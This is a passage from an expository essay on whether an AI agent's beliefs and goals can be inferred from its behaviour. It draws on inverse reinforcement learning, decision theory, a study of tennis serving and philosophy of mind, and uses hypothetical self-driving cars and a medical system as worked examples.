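Such counts are only a rule of thumb, since some equations may be redundant and others may have no solution. But the last two rows differ greatly in how much they leave unknown. An investigator who knows the beliefs is close to knowing the rewards, but knowing the rewards still leaves much about the beliefs undetermined.

A policy that never randomises gives even less information about the agent's beliefs. With three actions in each of ten states, there are only 59,049 such policies, so each one must be consistent with a continuous range of possible beliefs.

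### Unknown rewards are a different problem

The row with a shortfall of 10 is the best known to researchers. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. As Cao and colleagues recount, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same optimal policy, even if the reward depends only on the state. Ng and Russell chose the one that made the observed policy stand out most from the alternatives. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the classical result in economics, from 2002.

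Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards remain possible for a softmax agent. The observer can assign any value she likes to each state, and there will be exactly one reward function that gives the states those values and also produces the observed policy. With the scale set to 1, it is

reward = log (probability of the action) + value of this state − discount factor × expected value of the next state

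There is one free number per state, which accounts for the shortfall of 10.

All these results assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities and that the agent acts on the same ones. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) make this explicit by treating the transition function as part of the behavioural model, the assumed rule by which the agent turns its rewards into a policy. The observer needs such a rule to infer anything, and even with unlimited data, several rewards may remain possible.

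If the agent's beliefs are false, she may do worse than that. Suppose she observes the mistaken avoider and assumes that it knows the true risks. Write *w* for what a collision is worth to the car, negative if it is a bad thing, and *c* for the cost of the delay. She reasons that the car swerved because

0.9*w* ≥ 0.2*w* − *c*, which means *w* ≥ −*c* / 0.7

If she also knows that the delay carries no penalty, she infers that *w* can't be negative, so the car either wanted the collision or was indifferent to it. But the mistaken avoider's *w* is −1, so she has ruled out its real goal. This differs from the well-known results, in which the observer is left with too many candidate goals.

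Rawat and Rust describe a system that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. A driver who avoids a hilly road may dislike hills, or may wrongly think that the road is slow. The difference may hardly matter for recommending a route she will accept, but it matters a great deal for predicting what she would do after learning the real travel time.

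Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning as a possible first step when the investigator can't get the agent's policy directly. She would infer a reward that explains the agent's recorded behaviour, then use it to reconstruct the policy. This could work even if the inferred reward is wrong, because a wrong reward may still reproduce the right behaviour, but for the same reason she shouldn't treat the reward as the agent's goal.

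How an agent discounts the future can also look like a false belief. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and later enjoy the benefit (30). It discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3. At the start the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. Once it has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home. The agent's only mistake was about what it would choose later, but an observer who knew these rewards and assumed ordinary discounting might well conclude that it had been wrong about exercise when it paid.

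### Savage and the surgeon's wife

Decision theorists studied the same problem earlier, with much richer data. In 1954, Leonard Savage asked what an observer could learn from an agent's preferences among all possible acts. An act, in his sense, assigns a consequence to every way the uncertain facts might turn out. He showed that if the preferences satisfy certain postulates, the agent ranks acts by expected utility, with a single probability for each event.

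Someone who would rather bet on rain than on sunshine for the same prize presumably thinks rain more likely. But as Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, this inference works only if the prize is worth the same to her in both cases. When its value depends on what happens, her utility is state-dependent.

Baccelli's main example comes from Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version he might be a surgeon himself, so she would like to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. Mr Smith believes the chances are even, but he would enjoy money only half as much if his wife died. A bet that pays 100 if the operation succeeds is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and one that pays 100 if it fails is worth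 0.5 × 50 = 25. Because he values the first bet twice as much, the theorist infers that he puts the chance of success at two thirds.

If Mr Smith would not care about money at all after her death, he would pay nothing for a bet on failure. The theorist would then infer that he thinks failure impossible.

In both cases Mr Smith's preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the theorist cannot tell from them that the inference has gone wrong. The theorist could detect some other reactions. Suppose his wife's death would make Mr Smith more cautious about money, so that its utility became the square root of the amount. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on one particular kind of success, with a probability of 0.1, than on failure, with a probability of 0.5. For a prize of 9, he would prefer to bet on failure. Such a reversal violates one of Savage's postulates.

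Baccelli attributes the general argument to the economist Edi Karni. For each state, one can multiply its probability by any positive number and divide the utility of every consequence in that state by the same number. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the ranking of acts is unchanged, because expected utility depends only on the products of probability and utility. Baccelli concludes that Savage's postulates support only one safe inference about belief, which is that an agent who cares what he gets in some event must give that event a probability above zero. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, also found that the probabilities are no longer unique once utility may depend on the event, and offered a separate economic argument for choosing one set.

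In the car example too, a difference in how bad the collisions are can lead to the same choice as a false belief. The mistaken avoider expects a loss of 0.1 from swerving and 0.6 from braking. A second car knows the true risks and also wants to spare the pedestrian, but expects a glancing blow if it swerves and a head-on impact if it brakes. It counts the glancing blow as a loss of 1/9 and the head-on impact as a loss of 3. Its expected losses are 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so it swerves too.

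Savage's theorist also knows far more about Mr Smith than an investigator can learn from a policy, because he knows how Mr Smith ranks every possible bet, including those that nobody will ever offer him. A policy gives only the action or actions that the agent chooses in each state, out of the few available there. So if a complete ranking doesn't determine an agent's beliefs, a policy doesn't either.

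### What the environment model adds

The investigator's true model of the environment doesn't help to distinguish the three swerving cars, because they are all in the same environment. They also take the same action, so any calculation from the environment and the action must give the same answer for all three. This includes the intention quotient and any score that might replace it. Counterfactual traces may distinguish some of the cars, if they act differently in other states. They can't distinguish a harmer from the avoider whose beliefs about outcomes are all reversed, because those two have the same policy everywhere.

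More observation doesn't reveal the agent's beliefs either. Cao and colleagues point out that with a long enough record, an observer can estimate both the policy and the transition probabilities by counting. But her estimate of how often swerving ends in a collision will approach the true 0.9, not the 0.1 that the mistaken avoider believes.

The environment model would be evidence about the car's beliefs if the investigator had reason to think they were accurate. A car that had swerved at pedestrians thousands of times and learned from the results would probably not still put the risk at 0.1. But she would need separate evidence that the car had this history and learned this way. Economists often assume that agents' beliefs match the true probabilities, an assumption they call rational expectations and that Rawat and Rust describe as strong. If the investigator assumed this, she could take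 the car's beliefs directly from the environment model, but she would be ruling out the mistaken avoider in advance.

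## Assumptions under which behaviour reveals beliefs

An investigator needs more than a car's policy to infer its beliefs. She may know what the car wants, have reason to think its beliefs are accurate, or be able to watch it in other environments or give it other goals. All of these narrow down what the car could believe, but they also rely on assumptions that may be false of that car.

### Known goals

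Rawat and Rust use professional tennis as an example of a setting where an observer can infer people's beliefs from their choices. The players' goals are fairly clear, so the observer can assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The example comes from *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), a study Rust co-wrote on how top players decide where to serve.

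A tennis player can serve to the receiver's left, right or body. Anderson and colleagues looked closely at ten pairings of server and receiver, such as Rafael Nadal serving to Novak Djokovic. For each direction, the server needs to know the probability that the serve lands in and the probability that he wins the rally if it does. Both probabilities may depend on the score and on where he hit his last two first serves.

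An observer can estimate the true probabilities from what happened to the serves. To estimate the probabilities the server believes, Anderson and colleagues assumed that he chooses the direction he thinks is most likely to succeed, apart from small random departures. They then searched for probabilities that would explain his choices.

The answer depended on what they counted as success. They tried three goals: winning the current serve (ignoring the second serve that follows a miss), winning the point, and winning the whole game. If the goal is to win the game, most servers' choices make sense only if they are too pessimistic about their own chances:

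| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Games won according to his beliefs, if his goal is the point | Games won according to his beliefs, if his goal is the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.8% | 58.4% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87.4% | 85.3% | 71.5% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 85.0% | 79.7% |

The goal of winning the game fitted best for only one of the ten pairings, Djokovic serving to Nadal. Winning the point fitted best for four and winning the serve for three. For the other two, a descriptive model with no goals or beliefs fitted better than all three. When Rawat and Rust describe the goal as winning the game, they use the version that the original study nearly always rejects. Even in tennis, where players obviously want to win, an observer can be wrong about the goal in a way that changes the beliefs she infers.

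Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers choose badly mainly because they have false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, not because they optimise badly. They calculate that with accurate beliefs, Nadal could have won about 92% of his service games against Djokovic, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt.

To get these estimates, Anderson and colleagues had to know the goal and also assume that the believed probabilities follow a simple pattern with 32 parameters. Describing the choices and outcomes in full, across all 324 combinations of score and recent serves, would take 4,536 numbers for each pairing.

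They also fitted the same probabilities to the server's choices and to the recorded outcomes. This keeps the estimated beliefs as close to the truth as the choices allow, which would be misleading for a car that is badly wrong. The mistaken avoider puts the risk of collision at 0.1 for swerving and 0.6 for braking, but the true risks are 0.9 and 0.2. Suppose the investigator knows that the car wants to avoid a collision and that braking has no downside for it other than the risk of collision, and she has records of equally many swerves and brakes. She can infer that the car considers swerving no riskier than braking, and the risks that best fit the records under that condition are 0.55 for both actions. She would correctly conclude that the car is mistaken but greatly underestimate its error.

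In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine worked on a similar problem in machine learning, inferring an agent's mistaken model of the dynamics from its actions.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) point out in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that a trained system may not pursue the reward its designers chose, but a proxy that merely correlated with it during training. They show that an observer who knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the reward can't predict the system's choices in a new environment at all.

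### Inferring beliefs and goals together

An investigator who doesn't know an agent's goal can assign probabilities to combinations of belief and goal, and update them by Bayes' rule as she watches the agent act. This is often called inverse planning, because she reasons backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that could have produced it. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used Bayesian models of this kind to describe how people infer what others believe and want.

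Suppose that, before the accident, the investigator would have assigned these illustrative probabilities to the five cars:

| Car | Before the swerve | After the swerve | After a second swerve, where braking is quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed avoider | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Informed hurrier | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| Mistaken avoider | 4% | 40% | 80% |
| Informed harmer | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| Mistaken harmer | 1% | 0% | 0% |

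The swerve makes it ten times as likely that the car is an informed harmer, because it rules out the two kinds of car that would have braked. But the other three kinds would all have swerved, so their probabilities remain in the ratio 5 to 4 to 1, which comes entirely from her initial estimates. If she had started by thinking harmers more common than mistaken avoiders, she would still think so after the swerve.

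In the last column, she then tests the car in a situation where the risks are the same but braking is quicker. The hurrier would now brake, so a second swerve rules out the hurrier. The mistaken avoider and the informed harmer would both swerve again, and repeating the test won't separate them. She could separate them by testing the car in a situation where she has good reason to think its beliefs are accurate. An avoider would then choose the safer action and a harmer the more dangerous one.

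### Correct beliefs

Economists who assume rational expectations need to infer only the agent's goal. Rawat and Rust explain that the observer can then recover all the rewards if she already knows the reward for one action in each state. In the example with ten states and three actions, these known rewards are the ten numbers she was missing. But if she is wrong about them, her other estimates will generally be wrong too. Her model will still fit the policy perfectly, so she can't detect the error from the data, and the model's predictions for new circumstances may be wrong.

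Bellot and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision it could make there, it gives the possible outcomes their true probabilities. They say this might be reasonable for an agent trained in that environment by reinforcement learning. They also assume at first that the agent maximises its expected utility, and that the observer can see its decisions, the outcomes and the resulting utility. Her data must include every possible decision, so the agent must have tried each one, unlike a car that has always swerved.

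Grounding concerns only the environment in which the observer has data. The mistaken avoider might be grounded in the streets where it was trained, even though it is not grounded in the situation where it hits the pedestrian. Bellot and colleagues ask how much an agent's behaviour in a familiar environment reveals about what it would do in an unfamiliar one.

### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Patients are of five equally common kinds, and the difference between them is hidden. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at a level that only some patients have naturally.

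The table shows two models the system might have learned. A 1 means the patient does well, and a 0 means the patient doesn't.

| Kind of patient | Has that blood pressure naturally | Without the second drug, both models: treatment 0 | treatment 1 | With the drug, first model: treatment 0 | treatment 1 | With the drug, second model: treatment 0 | treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
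| 2 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share doing well | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models match on everything that anyone has observed, so we can't tell from the system's record with its current patients which one it uses. But they differ for patients on the second drug, where treatment 1 is better by 0.6 in the first model and treatment 0 is better by 0.4 in the second.

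Many other models also fit the data. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already have the right blood pressure. Half of them do well on treatment 0 and all of them on treatment 1, so they contribute 0.2 and 0.4 to the overall shares of patients who do well. Nobody has seen the other 60% with that blood pressure, so the system might believe that all of them would do well on a given treatment, or that none would. Across all the models that fit, the overall share therefore ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0, and from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1.

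The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 can be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and as high as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues express the maximum of 0.8 as a minimum of −0.8 for the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1. The observer can rule out a treatment only if she knows that the system considers the other one better, whichever model it has learned. Both minimums are negative, so she can't rule out either treatment.

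More of the range favours treatment 1, but this doesn't make it more likely that the system prefers treatment 1, because the bounds show which beliefs are possible without showing how probable each one is.

The behaviour does reveal something, since without any data both minimums would be −1. It reveals less if the assumptions are weaker:

| What the observer assumes | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
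|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs about its present patients are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Those beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The beliefs are right, but the system pursues a proxy for health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The beliefs are right, but the system is told only that blood pressure now works differently | −1 | −1 |

The figures in the second row are estimates from random sampling. In the third row, when the observed measure counts a patient as healthy, the system's proxy does too at least 90% of the time. The last row applies if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. In that case, its past behaviour doesn't constrain its preference at all.

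A stronger assumption would let the observer predict the system's choice. If the system believed that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and health, it would expect everyone on the second drug to respond like the patients who have that blood pressure naturally. It would then expect half of them to do well on treatment 0 and all of them to do well on treatment 1, so it would choose treatment 1. But the observer would need to know that the system believed there was no such factor.

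The same problem arises when a self-driving car has an accident on an unfamiliar kind of street. Its record on other streets may be good evidence that it knew the risks there. But its beliefs about the new street depend on which of many possible models it learned, and its record may fit all of them equally well.

### Harm and fairness from the agent's point of view

Bellot and colleagues also ask how much harm an agent thinks it is doing. They define the harm of a decision as the probability that someone would have done well under a default decision but does badly under the agent's. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so an agent that knows how likely each outcome is still needs a belief about how often the same person would have both.

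They write in their introduction that an agent's view of the harm it does can "provably not be inferred" from its behaviour alone. But their theorem gives a range for it, and they comment that it can be "inferred approximately" from data. (The formula they print seems to be for a different quantity, the probability of doing well under both decisions. The calculation below uses their definition of harm.)

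The pedestrian's true chance of escaping unhurt is 0.8 if the car brakes and 0.1 if it swerves. The harm of swerving compared with braking is the probability that the pedestrian would escape if the car braked but not if it swerved. This is at most 0.8, the chance of escaping if the car brakes. It is at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, because the chance that the pedestrian would escape either way is at most 0.1. So a car that knows the risks must put the harm between 0.7 and 0.8.

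This range is narrow, but it depends on assuming that the car's beliefs are correct. By the same calculation, the mistaken avoider puts the harm between 0 and 0.1. It swerves just as the informed harmer does, so the introduction's claim is right if "behaviour alone" means behaviour without the assumption of grounding.

Even grounding doesn't help an observer infer whether an agent considers its decision fair. Under the definition that Bellot and colleagues adapt, an agent considers its decision fair to a group if it believes the same people would have done equally well had they belonged to another group. Suppose the medical system correctly expects 60% of the women it treats to do well. Its data don't show how those women would have done as men, so it could believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of them would have done well. Subtracting the 60% gives a difference anywhere from −0.6 to 0.4.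 For a grounded agent, this range always has width 1 and includes 0, so an observer could never conclude that the agent considered its decision unfair.

### Several environments

Watching an agent in more than one environment can reveal its goal. Cao and colleagues consider two softmax agents that have the same reward function but act in different environments or discount the future differently. If the differences are large enough in the right way, an observer can recover the rewards except for a constant added to all of them. The same action earns the same immediate reward in both environments but leads to different futures, so the observer can tell how much of the action's value comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows.

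Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent test. The observer builds a matrix from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors, and calculates its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. She can recover the rewards if and only if the rank is one less than twice the number of states. With ten states there are 20 unknown state values, ten for each environment, and she needs 19 independent equations rather than 20 because one constant is undetectable.

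Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A car might get a reward whenever the sun shines, but it can't make the sun shine, so this reward never affects how it drives.

These results also assume that the agents' beliefs are correct. If the beliefs are unknown, adding a second environment can leave the observer with more unknowns to resolve. With ten states and three actions, the second policy gives her 20 more numbers, but the agent's beliefs about the second environment add 270 unknowns. The number of unknowns in excess of known numbers therefore grows from 280 to 530, unless she can assume that the agent's beliefs about the two environments are related.

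### Several goals

An investigator can learn more about an agent's beliefs by keeping the environment the same and changing the agent's goal. Suppose she can set the car's goal. She keeps the loss from a collision at 1 and varies the loss from braking. As before, the car swerves whenever it thinks the extra risk of swerving is smaller than the loss from braking.

For the informed avoider, the extra risk is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so it brakes until the penalty for braking exceeds 0.7. For the mistaken avoider, the extra risk is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so it swerves even when braking carries no penalty, and brakes only if the reward for braking exceeds 0.5. The penalty or reward at which a car switches therefore reveals the difference between the two risks it believes in.

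She can then change the goal again so that a collision after braking no longer counts as a loss. The car now swerves if its believed risk of swerving is below the penalty for braking. The mistaken avoider switches when this penalty is 0.1, and the informed avoider when it is 0.9. She can combine the two results to work out that the mistaken avoider puts the risk of braking at 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

This resembles offering bets to Mr Smith, whose choices were misleading because money would be worth less to him if his wife died. The investigator avoids that problem by deciding what each outcome is worth to the car.

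Larger problems require more goals. With ten states and three actions, a softmax agent's policy for each goal supplies 20 numbers, and there are 270 unknown beliefs, so an observer would need at least 14 goals. The agent must also adopt whatever goal the observer gives it and keep the same beliefs throughout. A planning program that takes its reward function as an input might do this. A car with a fixed policy does not, because the observer can change the situations it faces but not its goal.

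Some theorems connect an agent's competence with its having a model of the world, including two from 2024 that Bellot and colleagues cite. Halpern and Piermont showed that if an AI system's behaviour satisfies certain axioms of rationality, a causal model of the world can formally describe it. Richens and Everitt reached the same conclusion for systems that can solve tasks in multiple environments.

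Observing a car's policy for one unknown goal doesn't show that the car meets the second condition. The investigator could run the policy in other environments, but she couldn't tell whether it was solving its task there without knowing what the task was. A car that hits pedestrians in every environment is very competent if it wants to hit them and incompetent if it wants to avoid them. If it wanted to avoid them but hit them because its beliefs were mistaken, it would not meet the condition, so the theorem couldn't be used to infer its beliefs.

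## Whether belief is anything beyond a pattern in behaviour

So far, the mistaken avoider has had beliefs that an investigator cannot find in its policy. A critic could reply that there is nothing there to find:

1. To believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways.
2. A complete policy lists every way in which the agent is disposed to act.
3. So a complete policy leaves out no fact about what the agent believes.

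If belief is nothing beyond a pattern in behaviour, two cars with the same policy have the same beliefs. The investigator may not know how best to describe those beliefs, but she has all the evidence there could be.

### Belief as a guide to action

In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. In one of his examples, a chicken believes that certain caterpillars are poisonous if it has had bad experiences with them and now won't eat them. Ramsey suggested identifying simple, wordless beliefs like this one by asking when the resulting actions would be useful. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, so the chicken believes that they are poisonous.

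But what is useful depends on what the agent wants, so a swerve doesn't show what a car believes unless we know its goal. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) recounts a general objection of this kind by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if he knows it is an ice cream, and not if he thinks it is axle grease offered as a joke. So the first premise cannot be true of each belief separately. At most, a whole set of beliefs and desires corresponds to a whole pattern of dispositions.

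Even a description of behaviour can presuppose beliefs. In a passage used in the online course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block points out that the same movements could be a throw or a dance to shake ants off, depending on their mental cause. This problem doesn't arise for a policy whose actions are purely physical, such as pressing the brake.

### Interpreting the whole pattern

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how an observer can predict what something will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it together. She treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. For an agent to believe something, he requires only that the belief be part of the interpretation that best predicts the agent's behaviour.

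He denies that this makes belief subjective. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. If they didn't realise that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would miss a real pattern in the broker's behaviour.

An interpretation also has to help with prediction. Dennett rejects the interpretation that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. It fits the lectern's behaviour, but we already know that the lectern will stay put. He could reject the interpretation that a car's only goal is to do whatever it already does for the same reason.

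Dennett's fundamental rule is to attribute the beliefs that the agent ought to have. From this he derives the more specific rule of attributing belief in all the relevant truths that the agent's experience has made available to it. False beliefs need a special explanation. If someone watched a gun being loaded and later says he didn't know it was loaded, we don't believe him without a very good story.

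The car ought to know the true risks, and a car on a public road ought to want to avoid pedestrians, so the observer predicts that it will brake. When it swerves instead, she has to give up one of these attributions, and the rules don't determine which. The car's training history might explain how it came to have a false belief or a strange goal, but its policy doesn't include that history.

Donald Davidson reached a similar position by asking how we could understand a stranger's language. We need to know what the stranger believes to work out what his words mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent. He thought we could recognise someone's errors only if we agreed with them about most other things. He also argued that only creatures with language have beliefs, so he would not have applied the principle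 to a car.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues place their method on Davidson's side. As they describe the debate, one camp thinks an agent's reasoning is enough to explain its actions, and Davidson's camp thinks the observer must add outside information through charity. They cite W. V. Quine for the first camp, which is odd, because Quine also relied on charity and Davidson took the principle from him. Their method is charitable in that it scores the car as if the car knew the true probabilities. But Davidson's principle applies to an agent's beliefs as a whole and allows for particular mistakes, and the mistaken avoider could be right about nearly everything else.

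### Quine's indeterminacy

Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The linguist can make any of these fit by changing how she translates other words. Quine argued that two complete translations could agree with everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible with each other. He thought there was no further fact about meaning that made one of them right, not even a fact the linguist could never discover.

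Someone who takes this view of the car can accept that many combinations of belief and goal fit its policy, but will deny that one of them must be the car's real combination.

Dennett accepts in principle that two interpretations of a person may be about equally good, but thinks that radically different ones are so rare in practice that we can ignore them. Alternatives are easy to find for simple systems. The mechanism in a thermostat could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are about temperature only because of what it is attached to. As a system gains more ways to perceive and act, fewer interpretations fit. A car that can only brake or swerve is much closer to the thermostat than to a person.

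### Block's machine

Block describes a machine that behaves like a thinker without thinking. It takes part in typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in that time, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every string in which one side's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with the three sentences typed so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

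Block's machine always replies sensibly, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He extends the example to behaviour in general. If a robot's eyes delivered a series of pictures made of black and white dots, there would be only finitely many series of a given length, so programmers could in principle list a response to each one.

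Block argues against behaviourist accounts of intelligence, because he thinks earlier objections had already refuted behaviourist accounts of belief. But we can build a similar example for the car. One car has learned a model in which the risk of a collision is 0.1 for swerving and 0.6 for braking, and uses it to decide to swerve. Another car has a stored list that pairs each situation with an action, and the action for this situation is to swerve. The two cars have the same policy, but only the first contains an estimate of the risk that an engineer could find and correct. The person who wrote the second car's list may have had an estimate in mind, but it isn't stored in the car.

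One could object that Block's machine is physically impossible. Even with only 1,000 possible sentences for each of 20 turns, there would be 10⁶⁰ strings, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A real machine that could talk this well would have to work out its replies. Dennett also thinks that only a system with a complex internal organisation could have the rich behaviour of a genuine believer.

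This reply works for conversation, but not for a narrow policy. The traffic study had about 120,000 states and three actions, so a list with one action for each state would take only about 30 kilobytes.

### Beliefs that make no difference

The first premise also has trouble with beliefs that don't affect any choice. Suppose the car estimates how likely the pedestrian is to be carrying an umbrella, but its goals don't depend on umbrellas. It will act the same way whatever the estimate is. Similarly, someone who is completely paralysed can still have beliefs, though he isn't disposed to do anything.

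Someone who thinks belief is only a pattern in behaviour can reply that these beliefs would affect behaviour in other circumstances. The car would use its estimate if it had to find someone with an umbrella, and the paralysed person would act on his beliefs if he could move. Block calls this a capacity rather than a disposition. To describe a capacity, we have to say what the agent would do given both a certain input and a certain internal state, such as wanting to find an umbrella.

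This makes the first premise more plausible but the second false. A policy specifies what the car does in each state given its actual goal and abilities, but doesn't specify what the car would do with different ones.

### Situations outside the MDP

Even with its actual goal, the car has dispositions that its policy leaves out. Suppose it could also turn into an empty side street, and the mistaken avoider and the informed harmer both know that turning there carries no risk of a collision.

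| Car | Believed risk of swerving | Believed risk of braking | Believed risk of turning off | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken avoider | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | turn off |
| Informed harmer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | swerve |

The two cars would now act differently. But the original MDP has no side street, so the policy doesn't cover this choice. Counterfactual traces wouldn't reveal the difference either, because they stay within one MDP and so never include a new action.

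Even someone who thinks belief is just a pattern in behaviour can accept that these two cars have different beliefs, because the pattern extends beyond the policy.

The harmer is harder to distinguish from an avoider whose beliefs about collisions are reversed in *every* possible situation. That avoider would be certain that turning into the empty side street leads to a collision, so it would swerve too. Charity favours calling the car a harmer, since it seems better to describe it as right about collisions and wanting them than as wrong about all of them. On Quine's view, this is a sensible way to choose a description, but it doesn't uncover a hidden fact.

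### Attributing beliefs and goals mathematically

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start with much richer data than a policy for one MDP. They assume that a theorist knows the probability of each response a system could give to every possible sequence of inputs. They then ask which beliefs and goals would make this behaviour optimal.

One formal account represents each combination of belief and goal as a "teleo-environment", which pairs the environment the agent supposedly believes it is in with a success signal the agent can't observe. The theorist may attribute the combination to the agent if the agent's policy maximises the probability of succeeding at least once in that environment, whatever the true environment is.

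The informed harmer aims to hit the pedestrian and expects to succeed with probability 0.9 if it swerves and 0.2 if it brakes. The mistaken avoider aims to miss the pedestrian and expects to succeed with probability 0.9 if it swerves and 0.4 if it brakes. Swerving is optimal in both cases, so the theorist may attribute either combination of belief and goal to a car that swerves.

If an avoider had the harmer's beliefs in reverse, its probabilities of success would be 0.9 and 0.2, the same as the harmer's. If the two cars also expected the same sensor readings, they would have the same teleo-environment, because the success signal doesn't indicate whether success is a collision or the absence of one.

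Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the agent does, any behaviour is optimal.

McGregor and his co-authors also prove, in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), that a policy is the *only* optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it never randomises. If tossing a coin between swerving and braking is optimal, then always swerving and always braking must be optimal too, because the coin's chance of success is the average of theirs. Conversely, for any policy that never randomises, the theorist can invent an environment in which any departure from it makes success impossible.

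The result assumes that the agent has unlimited memory. A driver, for example, might need to take the second exit but be unable to remember whether he has passed the first. He takes the wrong exit if he always turns off, and misses both if he never does. His best policy is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds one time in four.

This uniqueness doesn't help an investigator infer beliefs from a policy. She could work out the policy if she knew the teleo-environment, but many very different teleo-environments can share the same uniquely optimal policy. McGregor and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no way to rank the attributions, so their framework lacks the part of Dennett's view that would let him reject the silly ones.

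Another of their examples shows how easily an observer could mistake a goal for a belief. An agent needs to succeed only once. With probability 0.9, it has already succeeded and is in environment X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it is in environment Y, where it hasn't succeeded yet and needs action B. It can't tell which, but it should choose B because its choice matters only in Y. An observer might conclude that the agent is sure it is in Y, when it thinks X is nine times as likely. Both attributions are permissible for what the agent does from then on, as long as the one that makes X more likely gives no value to a second success there.

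### Intentional action without beliefs

Another approach is to look for intentional action without attributing any beliefs or goals to the agent. *The structure of intentional action*, by Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, proposes five measures based only on an agent's actions and the events around it. Empowering Human Intentions' *Publications* page lists the paper under the 2026 Artificial Life Conference.

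Pandžić and his co-authors draw the five features from neuroscience and measure them with information theory:

| Feature | What counts towards intentional action |
|---|---|
| Conflict | The action is hard to predict from current events |
| Control | The agent takes the action despite events that made it less likely |
| Memory | Past actions help to predict the next one |
| Endogeny | No single event helps much to predict the next action |
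| Complexity | Events together predict the action better than they do separately |

They treat intention as a matter of degree, and none of the five features is enough by itself. For instance, an agent that chooses its actions by rolling a die would score highly on conflict.

The measures may be hard to satisfy together. Suppose a car swerves if exactly one of two things is true: the pedestrian is walking, or there is oncoming traffic. If the two are independent and each is true half the time, neither alone helps to predict the action, but together they determine it. The car scores 1 bit for complexity, the maximum when there are two actions, but 0 for conflict, because anyone who knows both facts can predict what it will do. Any car with a fixed policy also scores 0 for conflict if the observer records the whole state, so a car that deliberately hits every pedestrian it can would fail the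 first test.

Pandžić and colleagues expect agents that plan with a model to score higher on memory, endogeny and complexity than agents that only react, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested their account empirically.

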